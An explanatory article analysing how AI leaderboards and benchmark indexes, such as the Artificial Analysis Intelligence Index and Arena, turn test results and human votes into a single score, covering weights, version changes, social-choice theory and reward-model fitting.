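The index is a weighted average of four categories, each counting for 25%. The categories contain nine benchmarks, mostly in English and mostly text. The current version, 5.0.1, uses the same weights as version 5.0. Artificial Analysis publishes all the weights, and the last column of this table is calculated from them.

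| Category | Benchmark | What the model has to do | Weight | Gain that adds one index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | office projects lasting several weeks | 15% | 133 Elo points |
| | AutomationBench-AA | workflows across business apps | 5% | 20 percentage points (131 of 657 tasks) |
| | GDP.pdf | questions about long professional documents | 5% | 20 percentage points (20 of 100 tasks) |
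| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes to real open-source software | 15% | 6.7 percentage points (9 of 132 tasks) |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | technical jobs on a command line | 10% | 10 percentage points (7 of 66 tasks) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | research workflows | 15% | 6.7 percentage points (5 of 70 tasks) |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | research-level physics problems | 10% | 10 percentage points (4 of 40 problems) |
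| General | AA-Omniscience, accuracy | factual questions on 42 topics | 10% | 10 percentage points (300 of 3,000 questions) |
| | AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | the same questions, without false answers | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| | HLE-Diamond | expert exam questions | 10% | 10 percentage points (100 of 1,000 questions) |

Four more physics problems are worth as much as 100 more exam questions, or as flawless work on 20 more long documents.

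AA-Briefcase needs a conversion because its result is an Elo rating, which comes largely from comparing two models' work at a time. Artificial Analysis puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

*x* = (Elo − 500) / 2000

A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.05 to *x*, which at a weight of 15% adds 0.75 index points. A model would need to score 7.5 percentage points higher on HLE-Diamond to gain as much. On the usual Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of comparisons. The 2,000-point range matters as much as the weight does. If Artificial Analysis had chosen a range of 1,000, the same 100 Elo points would add 1.5 index points, and the table would still list the weight as 15%. The company says it may change these settings as models improve.

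The choice of questions can stretch a scale in the same way. CritPt has 70 problems, but the index leaves out 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 72% on the remaining 40, and Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both models solved the 30 easier problems every time, their scores on the full set would be 84% and 78%, and Astra's lead would shrink from 11 points to about 6. Dropping the easier problems gives each remaining one 1.75 times as much influence on the index, even though CritPt's weight stays at 10%.

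### What has a weight of zero

Artificial Analysis tests visual reasoning, speech and multilingual ability (in 16 languages) separately, so a model that performs poorly in Swahili loses no points on the index. The company also reports safety separately, in a Safety Index launched on 1 December. It says the Safety Index measures how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones.

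Cost and speed are listed separately from the index. Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models for intelligence but was the most expensive of 73, at $26.54 for an average task. Listing cost separately lets buyers weigh it against intelligence themselves, at least roughly. Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 a task at launch and scored 58, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored 55. Someone who picks Opus over Sol therefore pays about $2.90 more a task for each extra index point.

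These scores also apply only if users don't limit how long a model works. At its lowest effort setting, Opus 5.5 costs $0.98 a task and scores 35, one point below the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 at full effort.

### Wrong answers and skipped questions

AA-Omniscience counts twice in the index. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer, when it could have given a partial answer or said that it didn't know:

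hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + skipped)

*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from January, describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. That can't be right, because the article gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which add up to more than 100%. By the formula above, about 40% of the model's answers were wrong. Subtracting that from 54% gives roughly the model's published net score of 13.

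Leaving partial answers aside, the two parts of AA-Omniscience contribute this many index points:

10 × right / all + 5 × skipped / (skipped + wrong)

Suppose a model faces 1,000 questions and considers guessing at 100 that it used to skip.

| | Right | Wrong | Skipped | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 400 | 300 | 300 | 6.50 |
| 50 of 100 guesses right | 450 | 350 | 200 | 6.32 |
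| 70 of 100 guesses right | 470 | 330 | 200 | 6.59 |

Guessing raises the model's score if about 64 of the 100 guesses are right. If the score were accuracy alone, guessing would never lower it, and with the net score (right minus wrong) the model would break even at 50 right guesses. A quiz player would be happy with a low threshold, but a pharmacist would want one far above 64%, since a wrong dose does more damage than "I don't know".

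The formula can also lower a model's score when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 600 questions right and 350 wrong and skips 50, which earns it 6.63 index points. A new version answers all 50 skipped questions correctly and makes no new mistakes. Its accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, but every question it fails to answer correctly is now a wrong answer, so its hallucination rate rises from 87.5% to 100% and it earns only 6.50 points. The drop is small, but it shows a flaw in the formula, because the new version is better by any standard.

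In April, Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience but did worse than the leading models on hallucination. The weights of 10% and 5% determine how much its accuracy offsets its hallucinations in the combined score.

### When one violation makes a task worth nothing

In AutomationBench-AA, a model works in simulated versions of apps such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to complete and guardrails the model must not break. The model's score on a task is the percentage of objectives it completed, or zero if it broke any guardrail.

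Within a task, good work can't make up for harm. A model that completes nine out of ten objectives but breaks a guardrail gets zero. But a model that does nothing also gets zero, so the score doesn't distinguish harmful work from no work. The penalty also depends on how much else the model achieved. The same violation lowers the task score by 90 percentage points if the model completed nine objectives and by 10 if it completed one, even if the harm is identical.

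Across tasks, a gain in one place can again offset a failure in another. One task adds at most 5/657 of an index point, or about 0.008, and one exam question in HLE-Diamond adds 0.01, so answering one more exam question correctly more than makes up for a violation. A company that gave an AI model access to its customer database would probably not accept that trade-off.

Several other benchmarks have all-or-nothing rules. In FrontierCode, a model scores zero on a coding task if its change fails any check that the software's maintainers would require for acceptance. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, and a model gets credit for a task only when it meets all of that task's criteria. Such rules can change how good a model appears. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, which gives credit for partial work, but it completed every objective without a violation in only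 41.6% of tasks.

### Re-ranking four models

The October launch figures are enough to test how much the ranking of four leading models depends on the weight given to science. Each model's science score is 60% Terminal-Bench-Science and 40% CritPt. Science has a weight of one quarter in the published total, so subtracting a quarter of the science score from that total and dividing the result by 0.75 gives the average of the other three categories.

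| Model | Published index (science 25%) | Without science | Science at 50% | Science only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 53.8 | 60.2 | 66.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55 | 52.5 | 57.5 | 62.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 48.5 | 43.5 | 38.4 |

Opus leads when science is excluded and when it has its published weight. Astra leads once science counts for more than about 35% of the score, which is a reasonable weight for a research laboratory. Because the published totals are rounded, that threshold could be anywhere from 25% to 42%. Astra's CritPt result also comes from a slightly lower effort setting than its total. Sol passes Opus only once science counts for about 65%. Moonshot's Kimi comes last of the four at every weight.

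Swapping the weights of the two science benchmarks, so that CritPt counts for 15% and Terminal-Bench-Science for 10%, leaves the ranking unchanged but cuts Opus's lead over Astra from 1 point to about 0.65. HLE-Diamond has its own weighting, an even split between reasoning and knowledge chosen by its makers. Opus and Astra both score 78% on reasoning, but Opus leads on knowledge, 58% to 50%. If the index used only the reasoning half, Opus's overall lead would be 0.6 points. With both changes, it would be about 0.25 points, which is too small to distinguish from rounding error.

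The gap between Opus and Kimi is much larger, but it depends on the choice of benchmarks in another way. Kimi was the best "open weights" model, meaning one whose files anyone can download, or in this case would soon be able to. Artificial Analysis reported that open models had fallen further behind, from 3 points under version 4.3 to 12 under version 5. Four benchmarks that were new or revised in version 5 make up half the index: FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt and HLE-Diamond. With Kimi's 25.5% on FrontierCode, a figure from Yang (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, the calculation is:

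- Opus 5.5: 0.15 × 46 + 0.15 × 59 + 0.10 × 61 + 0.10 × 68 = 28.7
- Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0.15 × 25.5 + 0.15 × 34 + 0.10 × 45 + 0.10 × 37 = 17.1

The difference is 11.5 points, nearly the whole gap. The other half of the index gives each model about 29 points.

Private tests may explain part of the gap, since Kimi's developers could have trained it on the old, public benchmarks and raised its scores there. But about 6.9 of the 11.5 points come from Terminal-Bench-Science and HLE-Diamond, whose questions are public. Kimi seems to be weaker than Opus at scientific research and expert exams, and about as good at the rest taken together. Whether a user should consider it 12 points behind or level depends on how much they need those abilities.

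A single model can score much higher in some categories than in others. Raschka (2026), who keeps a gallery of model designs, lists category scores beside the official total for this reason. Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26, with 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

### Five versions in ten months

Artificial Analysis has changed the index often in 2026.

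| Version | Main benchmarks dropped | Main benchmarks added | Agents or knowledge work | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | general knowledge, competition maths, competition coding | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 (June) | following instructions | none, but harder versions of three | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 (September) | graduate-level science questions | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
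| 4.3 (September) | customer support in banking | AutomationBench-AA | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, scientific coding, long documents | FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench-Science | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

(The categories also changed. For example, GDP.pdf moved from general ability to knowledge work in version 5.)

A common reason for dropping a benchmark is saturation, meaning that the best models all do so well that it no longer separates them. By January, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview both scored almost 97% on the competition maths. Dropping such a test barely changes the order at the top, because the top models' scores on it are nearly the same, but it does change what a point on the index means. Following instructions has had a weight of zero since June, when models had become too good at it to be told apart, although users presumably still want a model that follows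 instructions. As saturated benchmarks are dropped, the index increasingly measures tasks that are still difficult for leading models, which need not be the tasks most people use them for.

The other stated reasons are to prevent gaming and to come closer to real use. Developers can train a model on public questions, so Artificial Analysis raised the share of the index with private questions or answers from 20% in version 4.1 to 60% in version 5. That makes cheating harder, but readers can't inspect most of the questions to see whether they resemble their own work.

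Many different weightings could be said to reflect "real use". In June, Artificial Analysis shifted weight towards agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) and made GDPval-AA, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, the heaviest benchmark at 20%. It cut that weight to 10% in September and removed the benchmark in October, though it still reports the results separately. The weight of the general category went from 18% to 30% in under three months, too quickly to reflect a change in what people use AI for.

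These revisions moved scores more than many new models do. The Decoder reported that the best score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 arrived. On 1 September, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026) put that model's score at 66. Later that month, its score under version 4.3 was 53. Anyone who compared the two scores without knowing the version had changed would conclude that Fable 5.1 had got much worse.

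Relative positions changed too. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) copied the scores on 7 June, nine days before version 4.1.

| Model | 7 June | Version 4.1, 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 |
| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 |

Opus's lead over Gemini grew from 4 points to 10, and DeepSeek overtook MiMo. At the top, Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.1 first and Astra second under version 4.2, but the two tied at 53 under version 4.3. Astra led on both benchmarks added in that version.

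Changing the graders can also affect a model's score. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that grade some of the answers and updated one benchmark. Most totals changed by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points.

None of this suggests bad faith. Artificial Analysis publishes a log of every change and says it held back updates to keep the index stable while companies were releasing major models. But the log rarely appears alongside a headline that a model "scores 58".

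### Indexes for six professions

Artificial Analysis also publishes indexes for particular fields, which Artificial Analysis weights by how often each capability comes up in real tasks there. It bases these frequencies on a list of work activities in the style of O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. Four of the components show how much the weights differ:

| Index | Knowledge of the field | Non-hallucination | Office projects (AA-Briefcase) | App workflows (AutomationBench-AA) |
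|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and accounting | 25% | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Strategy and operations | 25% | 5% | 30% | 35% |
| Legal | 30% | 15% | 25% | 5% |
| Healthcare and medical | 25% | 10% | 25% | 15% |
| Engineering | 30% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Economics | 30% | 0% | 30% | 0% |

This is an improvement for buyers. App workflows count for 5% of the general index but 35% of the strategy and operations index, because people in that field spend more time on them. The weights are also based on something other than the company's preferences.

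Frequency is only one possible measure of importance, and it doesn't reflect how much harm a mistake does. Avoiding invented drug doses and interactions counts for 10% of the healthcare index, while avoiding invented court cases counts for 15% of the legal one. In healthcare, one more percentage point of medical knowledge offsets a rise of 2.5 points in the hallucination rate, compared with 2 points in law. A hospital that weighted errors by their consequences would be unlikely to choose those rates. The engineering index gives the hallucination rate no weight.

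The components are also broad proxies. The legal index uses HLE-Diamond to represent statutory interpretation, and the finance index uses it to represent valuation. Artificial Analysis runs two tests of health conversations and one of legal drafting, but none of them is part of the healthcare or legal index.

### Estimating one underlying ability

A rater can also avoid setting weights by hand. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* instead estimates one capability score for each model from results on many different tests. Epoch AI, a research group, borrows its method from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. It treats each benchmark result as a product of the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty:

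expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the published results at once.

If two models have capabilities of 1 and 2, and *a* is 1, they should score 50% and 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 1, and 95% and 98% on an easy one with a difficulty of −2. The formula treats the 23-point gap on the hard test and the 3-point gap on the easy one as the same difference in ability, so saturated tests need no special treatment. Models don't all have to take every test, as long as the results overlap enough to link them. Old and new models can then share one scale, without the drop in scores from 73 to 50 that came with a new set of benchmarks. Artificial Analysis launched a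 Progress Index with version 5 for the same purpose.

How much each ability counts towards Epoch AI's score depends on which benchmarks go into the calculation, so nobody has to decide that coding counts for 25%. If twenty benchmarks test maths and coding and one tests honesty, *C* will mostly reflect maths and coding. The slopes make this effect stronger. If honesty has no connection with the other abilities, scores on the honesty test won't rise with *C*, and the test will get a slope near zero. A model's result on that test will then hardly affect its capability score, however much people care about honesty. To get the same result with a weighted average, someone would at least have to write down a weight of about 0% for honesty.

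The formula also assumes that the benchmarks all measure one ability. If the slopes are positive, the model with the higher *C* should do better on every benchmark, and the calculation treats any exception as noise.

### How far results rise and fall together

If benchmark results mostly follow one common factor, this assumption does little harm, and the weights in an ordinary index matter less. Two studies from 2024 provide good evidence for such a factor across models in general. The psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the results of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the scores were positively correlated and shared a strong general factor. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that three components accounted for about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark results, most of it due to the first.

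Scores on the Intelligence Index before and after its June revision are also closely correlated, at about 0.92 across the six models in the table above, despite the new weights and harder tests. A reader who wants to know whether a model is near the front or far behind will get much the same answer from most sensible indexes.

But a general factor is easiest to find among models that differ greatly in size and training, just as rich countries do better than poor ones on nearly every indicator. It is less informative about the few models a buyer is likely to be choosing between. Ilić and Gignac's general factor also comes from tests of reasoning, knowledge, language and maths, so it can't show whether models that score higher on those tests are also more honest or safer.

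Among the leading models in October, six each ranked first on at least one of version 5's nine benchmarks. Claude Opus 5.5 led on three and GPT-6 Astra on two. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67%, but on Terminal-Bench-Science, where models also work on a command line, it scored 34% and Astra scored 63%. No single value of *C* for each model can reproduce both results. The one-factor formula would have to treat one of them as noise, but that result could be the most useful figure available to a buyer who wants a model for server maintenance or laboratory data.

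## Turning votes and wins into one score: leaderboards and reward models

The makers of a weighted average of benchmark results can publish its weights, and readers can dispute them. Some other ratings of AI models have no such weights and start instead from votes, in which people pick the better of two answers, or from wins, in which one model outscores another on a test. A formula turns these results into one score per model, and the formula still determines whose preferences or which test results prevail when they conflict.

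### Three formulas for counting wins

An option's mean win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against each rival, averaged across rivals. The Borda count, which the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, gives an option one point for every rival ranked below it. With three options, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. Unless there are ties, both methods produce the same order.

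Suppose 100 people rank three chatbot answers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 people | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| 40 people | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Borda points | 120 | 140 | 40 |
| Mean win rate | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

A beats both B and C in 60% of the rankings, so its average win rate is 0.6. B beats A in only 40% but beats C in all of them, so it averages 0.7 and comes first, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A to B. If C drops out, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, even though nobody has changed their mind about A or B.

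Both results are defensible. B is everyone's first or second choice, while 40 people think A is the worst of the three, so B may be the better compromise. But the Borda count picks B by treating the number of places between two answers as a measure of how much someone prefers one to the other. The 40 people put C between B and A, so each of them gives B a two-point lead, while each of the 60 gives A a one-point lead. These leads add up to 80 points for B and 60 for A. Whoever put C on the list therefore gave the 40 people extra influence, though the rankings can't show whether they care twice as much.

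In practice, people rarely rank a whole list. They usually compare two answers at a time, and different people see different pairs. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, can handle such data. It gives each option a score, and the difference between two scores determines how often one should beat the other:

probability that A beats B = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B. If they are equal, each option should win half the time. A computer looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If every pair comes up equally often, the resulting order is the same as with mean win rates, so B comes first in this example too. The fitted scores fit the votes badly:

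| Pair | People who prefer the first option | Bradley-Terry estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

On the Elo scale that leaderboards commonly use, B would lead A by 53 points, and a reader would conclude that most people prefer B. The model assumes that all three answers lie on a single quality scale, but these 100 people don't share such a scale.

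The ranking also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare A with B twice as often as they compare either one with C, A and B tie. If they compare A with B more often than that, A leads. The frequency of each comparison therefore acts as a weight, though people don't usually call it one.

### Arrow's theorem

A better formula can't remove this problem completely. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options and at least two voters, no rule for turning individual rankings into one overall ranking can meet all of these conditions:

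- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a consistent ranking, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
- If every voter ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single voter always gets their way.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the voters order those two, and not on where they put C.

The Borda count and mean win rate break the last condition, as the example showed. Majority voting on each pair meets it but can break the second condition. If one voter ranks A over B over C, another ranks B over C over A, and a third ranks C over A over B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is a majority cycle, and it leaves no top choice.

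*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applies the theorem to AI testing by treating the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. In one benchmark that used mean win rates, the order among the top fifth of the models changed when the other four fifths were added to the ranking.

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. An average of numerical scores uses more information, and adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages as long as the scale stays fixed. But as Zhang and Hardt point out, averages depend on whether a point on one task is comparable to a point on another. They tested this by mixing random labels into some tasks' answer keys. This noise keeps the models in the same order on a task but brings their scores closer together, which reduces the task's influence on the average.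 It was enough to change the order of the models on a well-known leaderboard.

They found the same pattern in seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that count wins. The more the model rankings differed between tasks, the more the overall ranking could change for reasons that should be irrelevant. They measured the largest change they could produce, not the typical change. Benchmark makers include many different tasks so that a ranking will reflect more than one ability, but that also makes the ranking less stable.

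### Cycles and flips in HELM MMLU

MMLU is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. HELM, a testing framework from Stanford University, records not only how accurately models answer them but also how long they take and how much text they produce. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, treated these metrics as the voters. On formal logic, three older models came out as follows, where less time and less text are better:

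| Metric | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length, so each model loses to another on two of the three metrics.

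Gordienko and colleagues found cycles like this in 51 of the 57 subjects. That count overstates the problem, because they searched every combination of three metrics out of six and counted a subject if any combination produced a cycle among any three models. In a broader test with 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases. But many of those cases compared only three or four models, and random rankings would have been consistent 67% of the time. With nine models and three metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 80% of cases.

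Ranking models by their average rank, which amounts to a Borda count, avoids cycles, but the order can change when a model is added. For each subject, the researchers ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, this reversed the order of at least two of the original 15. On high school world history, the added model was Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15. It was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. Claude fell from third to fifth overall, and GPT-3.5 rose from fifth to fourth. A buyer choosing between the two would therefore have got different advice depending on whether the table included Llama-2.

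Arrow's theorem requires a rule to work for every possible combination of rankings, but real metrics don't produce every combination. If their rankings have enough structure, majority voting can meet all the other conditions. Gordienko and colleagues tested for three such structures:

- Single-peaked rankings: someone can line up the models so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
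- Group-separable rankings: any set of models splits into two groups, and each metric places one group entirely above the other.
- Near-consensus: any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

For the first two structures, the guarantee also requires an odd number of metrics. On questions about human ageing, for example, GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 the fastest and GPT-4-0613 the briefest. The rankings are single-peaked when the models are placed in a line with GPT-4-0613 in the middle, and that model beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

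The rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 settings, or 41%. In 1,620 settings, at least one of the three structures held in all 57 subjects. But a coherent ranking was easiest to get when the measures were similar. The test included four versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match the text of an answer. Rankings were single-peaked in all subjects in 411 of the 415 settings that used only these versions, compared with 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or length.

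Rankings can also be consistent because the metrics count one thing twice. Majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 99.94% of cases with two versions of accuracy and one measure of efficiency, but in 81% with one version of accuracy and two measures of efficiency. This is probably because the two versions of accuracy nearly always agree and so outvote efficiency, much as the two overlapping safety criteria did in the choice of Denver's police bullets. Although majority voting has no stated weights, whoever picks the metrics decides how many votes accuracy gets.

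When majority voting yields no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they suggest shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. Users can then make the value judgment themselves, choosing from the shortlist according to their own priorities. In a separate collection of 80 datasets, 40 gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had one model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 allowed a shortlist.

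### How hard each rule is to rig

A developer can also cheat by training a model on the test questions. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, compare this to bribing voters. A developer who trains on one task "buys" that task's vote. They calculated how many tasks each model would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that it would then get a perfect score on those tasks and the same score as before on the rest. The table shows the median number across models:

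| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

A plain average is easy to rig because a model can raise it a great deal by cheating on the few tasks where it was weakest. With mean win rates, the best a model can do on any task is beat every other model, and the margin doesn't count, so it has to cheat on many more tasks.

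These medians describe typical models, which start far from first place. Developers of strong models have more reason to cheat, and their models need smaller gains to reach the top. On MMLU, 14% of the 22 models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer if the ranking used mean scores, compared with 5% if it used mean win rates, a difference of only two models. On BIG-Bench Hard, pairwise majority did slightly better by this test, with 0.33% of models able to reach first place, compared with 0.49% for mean win rate.

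HELM moved in the opposite direction. It originally used mean win rates because its tests had different scales, but its new leaderboard in 2025 used mean scores, partly because win rates depend on which other models are in the table. The rule that best resists cheating therefore also lets an irrelevant model change the order. Whoever chooses the rule has to decide which fault is worse, based partly on how much cheating they expect and partly on whom they would rather protect from a misleading rank.

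### Whose votes and which prompts count on Arena

Arena, originally Chatbot Arena, is the best-known leaderboard based on people's votes. A user types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the user picks the better answer. Arena then fits a Bradley-Terry model to these "battles" to produce the scores. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. Under its former name, LMArena, it published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*.

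The voters are whoever chooses to use the site, and people who use it more have more influence on the scores. They also choose the prompts, so each subject counts in proportion to how often people ask about it. Suppose a model wins 70% of battles about coding and 45% of the others. If coding makes up 20% of battles, the model wins 50% overall. If that share rises to 30%, it wins 52.5%, a gain of about 17 Elo points against an evenly matched rival, even though the model has not improved.

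The mix of prompts changes over time. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in March the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. These battles tend to involve longer and harder prompts, with more coding and more instructions to follow. Arena wanted more votes so that ranks would settle faster, but the change also gave such prompts more weight.

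Arena decided to correct for two patterns in these new votes. People favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. The first is plainly an error, since an answer's position doesn't make it better. The second may arise because people find a familiar style easier to recognise, but they may also reasonably want a conversation to continue in the same manner. By correcting for the second pattern, Arena treats that preference as noise.

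Arena has also changed whose votes count. Members of a Discord community could once vote on videos made from other people's prompts, but since voting moved to Arena's own site, only the person who wrote the prompt can vote. That person knows best what they wanted, though an onlooker might be better at noticing that a video is offensive. Since September 2025 Arena has also discarded votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns, on the grounds that their choices are arbitrary, but sincere voters with rare tastes could presumably show similar patterns.

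Readers can choose a leaderboard with a different mix of prompts. Separate leaderboards cover eight occupational fields, including medicine and law, and an Expert leaderboard uses only the 5.5% of prompts that Arena classes as most demanding. These leaderboards are more useful to a hospital or law firm than the overall score is, but headlines still usually feature whichever model leads the overall table.

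The choice of opponents matters too, as the example of A, B and C showed. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, lets it retire a model from battles if several other developers offer cheaper models with better overall scores. Arena normally picks public models for battles with equal probability, but makes some adjustments. An April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gave the example of showing new and leading models more often. Arena reweights the votes to compensate and says that its scores therefore "remain unbiased". The reweighting addresses how often each model appears in battles, but doesn't settle which models should be on the list.

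Developers may test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels before choosing one to release. If five versions are equally good, the one with the highest test score was probably lucky. Arena marks that score as preliminary until the released model has enough fresh votes, which should remove the effect of luck but not any other benefit of the testing. Arena also shares conversation data with developers to help them improve their models, and they can use it to make a model do better with Arena's voters.

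Beside each model's rank, Arena publishes a rank spread, meaning the best and worst ranks the model could plausibly have given the margin of error in the scores. The spread is useful, since *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, 2026) found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in 100,000, could change which model came first if those particular votes were chosen for their effect on the ranking. The rank spread covers chance variation in the votes, but not the effect of using different voters, prompts or corrections.

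### What counts as style

Arena's most consequential correction is for style. People often prefer long answers with headings and bullet points, whether or not the content is better. In August 2024 Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the Bradley-Terry formula: the length of an answer and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists. With length alone, the formula is:

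log-odds that A beats B = *a* − *b* + *g* × (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

The computer estimates *g*, the effect of length, along with the models' scores. Dividing by the combined length makes sense because 20 extra words hardly matter in a 500-word answer but double the length of a 20-word one.

Suppose that model L's answers are typically twice as long as model S's, which makes the fraction ⅓, and that L wins 60% of their battles. L's log-odds of winning are then about 0.41. If *g* is 1.5, length contributes 0.5, so L's own score is about 0.09 below S's. The corrected leaderboard puts S first, even though voters chose L's actual answers 60% of the time, because the formula estimates that L would win only 48% of battles if both models wrote answers of the same length.

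The correction moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B. Length had a much larger effect than formatting.

Correcting for length makes sense because developers can otherwise gain votes by padding answers, which most people would probably not want if they thought about it. But some answers are longer because they contain more. Li and colleagues acknowledge that explaining each step in a calculation can make an answer both longer and better, and that their method can't distinguish this from padding. They also write that what counts as a distorting factor is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

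Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes how SEAL Showdown, a rival leaderboard, corrects for length, formatting and loading time. Correcting for loading time helps to isolate the quality of the text, but people who use a chatbot all day may care how long they wait. Arena has also tried to separate emotional tone from substance, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues describe in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* A warm tone might be padding in an answer about tax but part of the substance in an answer about grief. In August 2025, Arena went back to the plain formula as the default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there.

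Replacing votes with observed behaviour doesn't remove such choices. In June 2026 Arena launched a leaderboard for AI agents that draws on signals such as file downloads and signs of users' disapproval. One signal, "steerability", originally measured whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it, so a model that made no mistakes got no credit. In September Arena changed the measure to count every turn it could judge, so a model now also earns credit for getting things right the first time.

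### Reward models and the Borda count

Developers usually apply the same Bradley-Terry formula to fit reward models, whose scores they use to train other AI models. They give a reward model the prompt and the two answers someone chose between, but typically no information about who chose or why.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". It includes differences between raters or their instructions, and anything else that affects a choice but isn't in the data. They proved that when there is hidden context, a reward model fitted this way ranks answers by their Borda count if it has enough data and every pair of answers is equally likely to come up. Developers who pool everyone's choices have therefore adopted a voting rule, probably without meaning to.

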